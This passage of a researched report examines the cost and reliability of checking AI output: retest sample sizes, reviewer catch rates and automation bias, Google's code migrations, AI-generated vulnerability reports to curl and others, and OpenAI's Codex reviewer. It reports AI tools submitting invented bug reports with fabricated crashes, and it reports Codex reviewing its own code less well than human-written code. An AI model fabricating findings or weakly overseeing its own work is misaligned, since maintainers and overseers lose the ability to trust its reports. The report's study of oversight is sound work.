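Running both versions on the same cases is more efficient, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. With D for the share of cases that only one version gets right, the number of cases is approximately:

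n = 7.85 × D / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Cases that get worse | Cases that get better | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 390 |
| 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,570 |
| 6.65% | 4.65% (unrelated errors) | 2,200 |

The fall is two percentage points in every row. Testing both versions on the same cases halves the labelling, even when their errors are unrelated. The firm doesn't know D in advance, and variation between runs increases D by adding changes in both directions.

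A set the size of Tursio's is too small to detect a fall of two points. With 110 cases, the fall would have to be about seven points for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even assuming no case improved. A small set is much more useful for finding common faults. If a new model mishandles 3% of requests, 110 random cases have about a 96% chance of including at least one that it mishandles.

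### What a firm can reuse at the next change

Suppose a firm has 30 prompts and changes models three times a year, so it runs 90 retests a year. With 2,200 cases for each prompt, it needs 66,000 labelled cases. If each case is an invoice field that takes 5 seconds to check, the labelling takes about 92 hours, and the firm can reuse the labels until its documents change. The retests produce 198,000 answers a year, which would cost about $800 at 0.4 cents each, and a program can compare them with the labels. People have to read only the answers that got worse. If 5% got worse at each change, people would read 9,900 answers a year, which would take 165 hours at a minute each.

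Free text takes far more work to retest because each model words its answers differently, so the old judgments don't apply to the new answers. If a person needs two minutes to judge each answer, 198,000 answers take 6,600 hours a year, which is full-time work for more than three people. A firm is unlikely to do this. Testing 110 cases per prompt reduces the work to 330 hours, but then the firm can detect only large drops in performance.

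Three changes a year is also more than a firm with one supplier would have to make because of model retirements alone. Verint has had to migrate about every 12 months, and at that rate all the recurring figures fall by two thirds. Firms that adopt new models for their quality or price will change models more often.

Verint reused some of its human judgments. Its three graders assessed a sample of answers once, and the engineers used the results to estimate how often an automatic grader was wrong. They could then run the automatic grader on every candidate model's answers and allow for its mistakes. This assumes that the grader is wrong equally often whichever model wrote the answer. The engineers considered that reasonable because the grader also has reference material, but a new model with a different style could still make it less accurate.

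An inaccurate grader also makes differences between models harder to detect. On Verint's documents, the best grader accepted 5 of the 14 answers that people had judged wrong. The engineers estimated that it passes 90.5% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones, though the second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 14 answers. At those rates, a true fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% would lower the graded score by only about 1.1 points. Detecting it with separate samples would take about 15,500 cases per version, compared with 2,200 for a perfect grader. Software can do the grading, but the firm still has to find thousands of realistic questions.

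Testing tools can be discontinued too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which developers used to store and run such tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told developers to move to another product.

### Whether better models need less retesting

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether a quick check is enough when a newer model is better on average. They asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation.

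From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three sets of questions, but results got reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each set. These regressions were real, since the same procedure almost never found a reliable change when Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the answers between models. The next upgrade, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5 on hard mathematics and 3.9 points lower on following instructions.

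Nearly all of the drop in instruction-following came from small departures from the required format. The drop was only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored them. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program expecting an exact format could stop working. Software can check formats without labels or human judgment, so even a quick test would catch this kind of regression.

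The study probably overstates how many answers would change in routine work. Xu and Wu chose sets with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On several better-known benchmarks, only 7% to 27% of questions were like that. Reading a clear invoice is easier still, so fewer answers should change.

Verint's results also partly support the manager. Seven of the ten model set-ups it compared were clearly more accurate than its old model, Claude 3 Haiku, on both test sets, with little or no change to the prompt. But the smallest Amazon model was about nine points worse on Verint's own documents, and Verint had already dropped two OpenAI models because they couldn't reliably produce the required format. The engineers could safely keep their old prompt, but they had to test it to find out which models it worked with.

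A firm can retest less if people review the model's outputs afterwards. If a clerk checks every field, the clerk will notice a worse model within days because there will be more to correct. A firm that accepts most fields without review may not notice the errors until a supplier complains. It also needs a fresh labelled sample to check its confidence threshold against the new model.

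## Who does the checking and how many errors they catch

Reviewers vary and often miss errors, though the calculations so far have mostly assumed a clerk who checks a field in 5 seconds and catches every mistake. In Bangladesh, the same operators typed land records and checked the model's drafts of them. Physicians validated the Korean breast cancer records, and Verint's own developers graded its test answers. Other organisations pay crowds of annotators. Often the checker is the person who will use the draft, such as a doctor replying to a patient. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

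### New tasks and time lost to correction

Some of the best evidence on ordinary workers comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with roughly 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained staff.

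Humlum and Vestergaard classed 35% of the new AI-related work as quality review or ethics and compliance. This implies that perhaps one user in twenty gained a checking task, even at the more active workplaces. The true amount is probably larger, since people who read over a chatbot's draft may not count that as a new task. Some of the work also falls on people who saved no time themselves. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new AI-related work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use.

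Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Checking therefore did not noticeably lengthen the working day, but payroll records don't measure how much of the time saved on drafting went into corrections. The survey also covers chatbot use in general, so its results are not specific to workplaces that replaced a narrow system.

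Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients examine correction more directly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 such studies. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A later analysis, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies in 146,000 conversations. The drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). Comparing texts provides weaker evidence of lost time than a timed trial.

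The amount of correction also varies greatly between people. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 41% of those using AI to write up consultations said they corrected nearly all of its notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* measured the edits to 960 notes. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% between doctors, and 14.9% of the notes were left unedited. Some of this variation may reflect differences between specialties, and a doctor may have read an unedited note carefully and found nothing wrong. Even so, a rule that a person reviews every output can lead to very different amounts of checking.

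### Why careful people miss errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. She argued that automation left these operators with a job that people do badly. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because they no longer practise them, and newcomers may never acquire them. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to notice its bad decisions.

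Later researchers named one part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the other 40 (30%) were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had made up the ratings, and 30% is a high error rate, so these figures don't show how often a real product misleads its users.

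Doctors trained to use AI still made more diagnostic errors when its advice was faulty in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole gap came from the three cases with faulty advice, accuracy on those was about 29 percentage points lower.

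The harm was smaller in a trial that used a model's own mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists became less accurate by adopting the error in 12 of those. Forming an opinion first gives only partial protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing the AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25% in 38 of 560 assessments, while good advice led them to correct a wrong judgment in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

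People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that people get into the habit of answering "absent" and do so before they have finished looking.

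Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than six radiologists who read the same 100 cases as a single set, in which half had cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

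People who review an accurate model's output are in a similar position, because errors are rare. An error rate of 0.5%, or five per 1,000, is close to the rate of cancer in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women. However, comparing an amount with an invoice is easier than searching an X-ray for something of unknown shape and position, so the rarity of errors may well affect clerks less.

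### Catch rates for planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known ones in AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they noticed omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

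Results from education are similar. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, and the rate rose from 29% when the AI's score was two points off to 55% when it was four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, if 1% of ratings were wrong, the experts would raise about 22 false alarms for every error they caught. Noticing an error didn't always lead to a correction. The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% where the AI was right.

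Reviewers do better when finding errors is their whole task and there are many to find. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in reports that the researchers had altered. They logged an average of 2.7 per reading when the report had three or four planted errors, and 4.2 when it had five to seven. If every error they logged was a planted one, they caught between 60% and 90% of them. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers stay alert when errors are that common, and misheard words are easier to spot because they often make no sense in context.

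Two medical studies of language models are also encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of the model's responses. Doctors supervising the model usually identified such content, and their assessments had fewer errors than those made without the model. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The drafts also had six omissions, but doctors writing the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

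Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite. They take especially long to find in legal briefs, as they do in extracted data. A lawyer can look up a citation to see if it exists, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that finding a controlling case that the model omitted requires redoing the research. A reviewer with only a few minutes to read a brief will catch a much smaller share of missing cases than of invented ones.

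### What each caught error costs

Checking a batch of N outputs takes N times the time per check. It finds N × error rate × catch rate errors. Dividing the first by the second gives:

Time per error caught = time per check ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

The table applies this to the firm whose clerks check all 2 million fields a month at 5 seconds each.

| Error rate | Time per error caught (80% catch rate) | Errors missed a month (80%) | Time per error caught (40% catch rate) | Errors missed a month (40%) |
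|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125 seconds | 20,000 | 250 seconds | 60,000 |
| 1% | 625 seconds | 4,000 | 1,250 seconds | 12,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,250 seconds | 2,000 | 2,500 seconds | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,250 seconds | 400 | 12,500 seconds | 1,200 |

If a better model cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5% and the clerks still catch 80% of errors, they work the same hours but find 8,000 errors a month instead of 80,000. Each error they find takes about 21 minutes of checking instead of two. But the number they miss falls from 20,000 a month to 2,000. Even if the clerks grow bored and their catch rate halves, they miss 6,000.

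In this example, the old model had a 5% error rate and people caught 80% of its errors, leaving a 1% error rate after checking. A new model with a raw error rate below 1% would let fewer errors through even if nobody checked its output. Above 1%, careless checking can cancel the gain. A new model with a 2% error rate would let through as many errors as the old one if the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%. These comparisons count errors but don't measure whether the remaining ones are more harmful.

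Checking every field saves time only if dealing with a missed error would take longer than finding it. If each check takes 5 seconds and 0.5% of fields contain errors, a perfect reviewer spends about 17 minutes per error found, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors spends about 21 minutes. False alarms add to this time. If a clerk wrongly queried 10% of fields and spent 30 seconds on each, the average check would take about 8 seconds.

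Reviewers may also check less thoroughly as a model improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who decides how long to look. If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

After V minutes of checking, the share of drafts that still contain an undetected error is the model's error rate multiplied by e^(−V/κ), where κ is the checking time that reduces this share to about 37% of its initial value. Another minute of checking saves time only while the share is above κ / (c − R), where c is the time lost to a missed error and R is the time needed to repair a detected one. If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 minutes and R is 10 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%.

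A reviewer who follows this rule stops when undetected errors remain in 0.85% of drafts, whether the model started with errors in 30% or 3%. A better model therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce missed errors until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer doesn't check at all. The clerks above spend a fixed 5 seconds per field, so a better model reduces the errors they miss but saves them no time. Real reviewers probably fall between these two cases.

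Trusting a model too much makes the work look quicker than it is. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the model is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes on each task, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

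That experiment is not direct evidence about people. Lijo also discusses an experiment in which some management consultants used a model for a task it handled badly. They finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had little at stake in an experiment.

### Helping reviewers catch more

A firm can estimate what share of errors its clerks catch by planting known errors among the outputs it sends for review. If they catch 80%, 100 planted errors are enough to estimate the rate to within about 8 percentage points. Checking those 100 takes the clerks about 8 minutes at 5 seconds each, but someone also has to create the errors and remove them afterwards.

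It is less clear whether planted errors make reviewers more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a test of seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having them work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only a burst of images with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

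If planting errors did work, it could be worth the time. Raising the error rate that clerks see from 0.5% to 5% would take about 95,000 planted fields a month, or 132 hours of checking. If that lifted the catch rate from 60% to 80%, clerks would find 2,000 more real errors at about four minutes each, far less time than it usually takes to find one at that error rate.

Highlighting the source of a value saves time more reliably. If a clerk needs 30 seconds to find and check a field but only 5 seconds to check one that is already highlighted, highlighting cuts the time per error caught to a sixth, assuming the catch rate stays the same. Lijo's model predicts that people also miss fewer errors when errors are easier to find. But a highlight can point to the wrong place. If the program had highlighted the footer date that Gemini mistook for an issue date, a clerk who compared only the digits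 would have approved the wrong date.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning have helped reviewers less than links to the source have. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can even increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Unlike the original page, an explanation is itself AI output that the reviewer has to judge, so it does not provide independent evidence.

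A second human reader can find errors that the first one missed. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. At a 0.5% error rate and 5 seconds per check, the first reader spends about 28 minutes per error caught. The second spends about 69 minutes per additional error, because fewer are left to find.

The number of errors caught also depends on how a firm combines the readers' answers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling more people's judgments generally reduced misses, but not when individuals missed more than half of the targets. If three independent readers each miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. Following up every item that any of them flags reduces this to 22%, but if each reader also wrongly flags 10% of correct items, the firm would have to recheck 27% of the correct items.

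AI systems can serve as additional readers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Fox and colleagues had more success with omissions when they had a model first list the facts in a transcript and then look for each one in the clinical note. Their most sensitive version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

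When people review fewer, better-chosen items, a larger share of those items contain errors. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) describes a program that checked 1,000 radiology reports for errors. Adding one step to extract the relevant text and another to filter out false positives cut the number of reports needing human review from 192 to 88, without reducing the number of errors detected. Reviewers therefore read less than half as many reports for each error found. How well a system selects items for review can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

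The choice of which items to review also matters, because reviewers can change correct answers into wrong ones. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, especially in decision tasks. If a model is more accurate than its reviewer on some kind of item, reviewing those items can take extra time and add errors, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

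## Software: reviewing generated code

A developer can check a rule-based tool's rule once, because the tool makes the same edit wherever the rule applies. A language model may edit each file differently, so a developer who wants the same assurance has to check every edit. Computers can do part of that checking by compiling the code and running its tests, an advantage software has over invoices and medical notes.

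### Checking a rule once

Google's *Large-Scale Changes* explains how the company makes a single change, such as renaming a widely used function, across its whole codebase. An engineer writes a program that finds and rewrites every use. A tool called Rosie splits the result into small pieces, runs every test that each piece could affect, and sends the pieces out for review. The teams that own the code came to trust these changes and often gave them only a cursory look. For mechanical changes, Google therefore prefers a single "global approver", an expert who knows what the edit should look like. The approver uses software to accept every piece that matches the expected pattern, and reads only the few that don't.

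Google used this method to move its software from x86 to Arm processors. According to *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025), Rosie generated 31,984 of the 38,156 changes, or 84%. Most were tiny, and together they made up 14% of the changed lines. One major batch added the same line to many projects' configuration files. At two minutes each, reading all 31,984 changes would take about 1,070 hours. If 1% failed to match the pattern, an approver could read just those in about 11 hours.

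Approving the rule doesn't guarantee that every program will work, because a correct one-line change can expose an old bug that didn't show up on x86 processors. Google therefore runs the converted programs on Arm servers and compares their crashes and errors with those of the x86 versions. If a program does worse, the system takes it off Arm, files a bug report for its owners and tries again 30 days later. In one large group of applications, Google had to reverse the move for 1.8% in early testing and for less than 0.8% in the final phase.

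The rules could not repair unexpected build or test failures, so Google built a language-model agent to fix them. To test it, the researchers undid 245 past changes. The agent got the code working again in 30% of cases, though the researchers warn that some repairs may contain mistakes the tests missed.

### Migrations written by a language model

Some code migrations vary too much for fixed rules to handle. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that lengthened identification numbers from 32 to 64 bits so that Google wouldn't run out of them. The code refers to these numbers under many names and in several programming languages. Developers had once taken about two years to migrate a single type of ID by hand.

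In the new system, software searches for places that use the number, and a version of Google's Gemini model rewrites the files. Each file then goes through six checks, cheapest first. The program checks that:

1. the model returned an answer
2. it changed more than the spacing
3. the new code has a valid structure that differs from the old one
4. the model, asked separately, considers the change necessary
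5. the code compiles
6. the tests pass

Any file that failed a check went to a developer. Developers also inspected every file that passed, corrected it where necessary, and sent it to the code's owners for final approval. The model generated 443 of the 595 changes, and people then edited 229 of those (52%). People wrote the other 152 themselves. The work involved 306 reviewers on 149 teams.

Code can pass all six checks and still be wrong. In a simplified example from the paper, a program reads the first bit of a toy's ID from position 31. In a 64-bit ID the first bit is at position 63, but the old line still compiles because the function already accepts longer numbers. Only a test with a suitable ID or a reader who knows what the line is for can catch the mistake.

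Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, describe a faster migration, in which Google moved old test files to a newer version of JUnit, a Java testing library. The engineers thought there were too many edge cases for a purely rule-based conversion. With the model, they converted 5,359 files in three months. About 87% of the generated code went into the codebase unchanged, but reviewers couldn't have skipped that code, because nobody knew in advance which parts would need changing. Human review was the bottleneck, so the engineers limited how many changes they generated each week.

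| Migration | Who wrote the changes | Automatic checks | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86 to Arm | Rules wrote 84% | Tests, then monitoring on Arm servers | Global approval in the final phase |
| 32-bit to 64-bit IDs | The model drafted 74%; people edited about half of those | Six checks, ending with a build and tests | A developer and a code owner for every change |
| JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 | The model; 87% of its code needed no edits | Builds and tests, with automatic repair attempts | The owners of the test files |

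Even with this review, the developers estimated that the model halved the total time for the ID migrations. Nobody timed the work, and the developers who gave the estimate had helped to shape the tool. They were comparing the model with migration by hand, but where a rule can do the job, checking the model's edits is extra work. Nikolov and colleagues still use rule-based methods for many steps, partly because the results of those methods don't change with the model version.

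Rules also have gaps. Google's existing rule-based tool for deleting code left over from finished experiments missed some cases and worked only on C++. Where one rule can cover most cases, having a model write that rule, as Allain and Khelladi did, would again let reviewers check the rule once.

### Bug reports with and without a working test

A fuzzer feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs until one causes a crash, then saves that input so a developer can reproduce the fault. A language model can look for bugs by reading the code, but its report may describe a fault that doesn't exist, and someone has to investigate to find out.

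The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, had to deal with many such reports in 2025. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, describes a report in which the faulty function, the debugging session and the crash were all invented. On February 1, 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because of the volume of junk, Stenberg recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

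The reports then improved quickly. By April, 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months, and many now came with a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the fault.

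Better reports have created more work for the maintainers, because a convincing report takes longer to assess than an obvious invention. Stenberg's slides give a range of hours to days per report. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the steps: verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared, write a public advisory, and discuss it all with the reporter and the team. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 gives a rate of about ten a day. If each takes four hours, ten a day is full-time work for five people.

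The curl team responded by making reports of minor flaws public from October 26 so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers. After a rise in AI-assisted code proposals, the project also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the code they submit.

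Vulnerability reports can take maintainers considerable work to assess even when they include a reproducer. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. They judged the remaining report completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

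The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only 11%. A reproducer can prove that a fault exists, but a person still has to decide whether an attacker could use it. The 11% is also partly due to curl having recently raised its bar for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but people more often had to write the fix themselves. Thirteen days after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

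An earlier review had an even lower yield. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, a security engineer spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI and found 22 issues. At that point, the project was treating one of the 22 as a confirmed vulnerability.

A review that finds no problems is weak evidence that code is safe. In August 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security found nothing more in curl. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, the security firm Aisle then ran its own system, which produced 29 reports and led to six published vulnerabilities. Fort's account appears on Aisle's website, but curl's maintainers also rate the firm highly. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits it with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else has found in curl, and notes that skilled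 people were behind the reports.

The Linux kernel's security list received five to ten reports a day in early 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, according to Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer quoted in Willison (2026). Most of the recent reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Different people using similar tools also began reporting the same bugs every day. Under the resulting rules, people who find bugs with AI should send them straight to the relevant maintainer with a reproducer they have verified (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*).

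Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, moved more of the checking into software. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised too many false alarms to be practical. A first batch of reports from Anthropic in early 2026 was much easier to handle because each report included a minimal test case that let staff verify the bug quickly, according to *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, and the system discards those it can't reproduce.

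Firefox releases in April 2026 fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla spent less time judging severity than curl's maintainers do, because it rates each bug by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it, without working out how. But people still had to write, review and test the fixes, and more than 100 people contributed code.

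In his slides, Stenberg quotes an estimate by Contrast Security, a security software vendor, of what happens without such filtering. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The half-hour is an assumption and the firm benefits from a high estimate, but even at three minutes each, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

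### Review time in everyday coding

Measurements of ordinary programming are less consistent. In a 2024 trial with 96 Google engineers, Paradis, Grey and colleagues estimated that AI tools cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024).

In early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on mature projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

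That result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used tools built on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small (METR, 2026). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the new data, found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. METR thought AI was likely saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

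These trials timed the whole task, so they don't show how much of that time was spent checking. The main 2026 figures on review come from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for software managers. In *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% of respondents said reviews take longer with AI, 24% reported time savings, and 47% saw no change.

The gap between 29% and 24% is small, and the answers are self-reported impressions. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, so survey answers could easily be wrong about the direction. The question also seems to combine two changes, since reviewers may have more AI-written code to read and may also have AI tools that help them read it.

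Other answers suggest that total review work has grown at many firms. Of the respondents, 32% said their releases had become larger with AI-generated code, and only 5% said they had become smaller. Even if each review takes as long as before, a firm with more changes to review will spend more hours reviewing them. Among respondents who still require a person to review every line of AI code, 38% said they now spend more time on review. The extra time therefore probably depends as much on a firm's policy as on the code.

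LeadDev also cites data from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In 470 open-source code proposals, CodeRabbit counted an average of 10.83 issues in those written with AI and 6.45 in those written by people. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in this finding, and its count doesn't measure how long the issues took to find or fix.

### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI trained a version of its coding model, Codex, to review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that most earlier attempts gave a model only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This was fast, but the model couldn't see how a change would affect the rest of the program. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run code to test a suspicion before it reports a problem. Even without special training, GPT-5 caught more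 serious problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access.

OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Its benefit from each comment is:

Benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is therefore worth making when its chance of being correct is greater than:

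(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that a correct comment saves two hours of later repairs, that checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm causes another five minutes of distraction. The reviewer should then make any comment with more than a 12% chance of being correct. If checking takes an hour, the threshold rises to 52%. Checking can take that long. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled that she first dismissed comments on her own code and discovered only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right.

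The tool reviews every code change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The tool commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure only what developers did. A developer may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one, and the figures don't include bugs the tool missed.

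Codex both writes and reviews the code, so it may miss some of the same problems in review that it missed while writing. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already found, and it caught more of them in human-written code than in Codex's. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when they gave it less computing power. They saw no sign in everyday use that oversight was weakening, but Trębacz reported that some developers had begun treating a clean review as proof that code was safe, a form of automation bias.

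### What a review costs at Cloudflare

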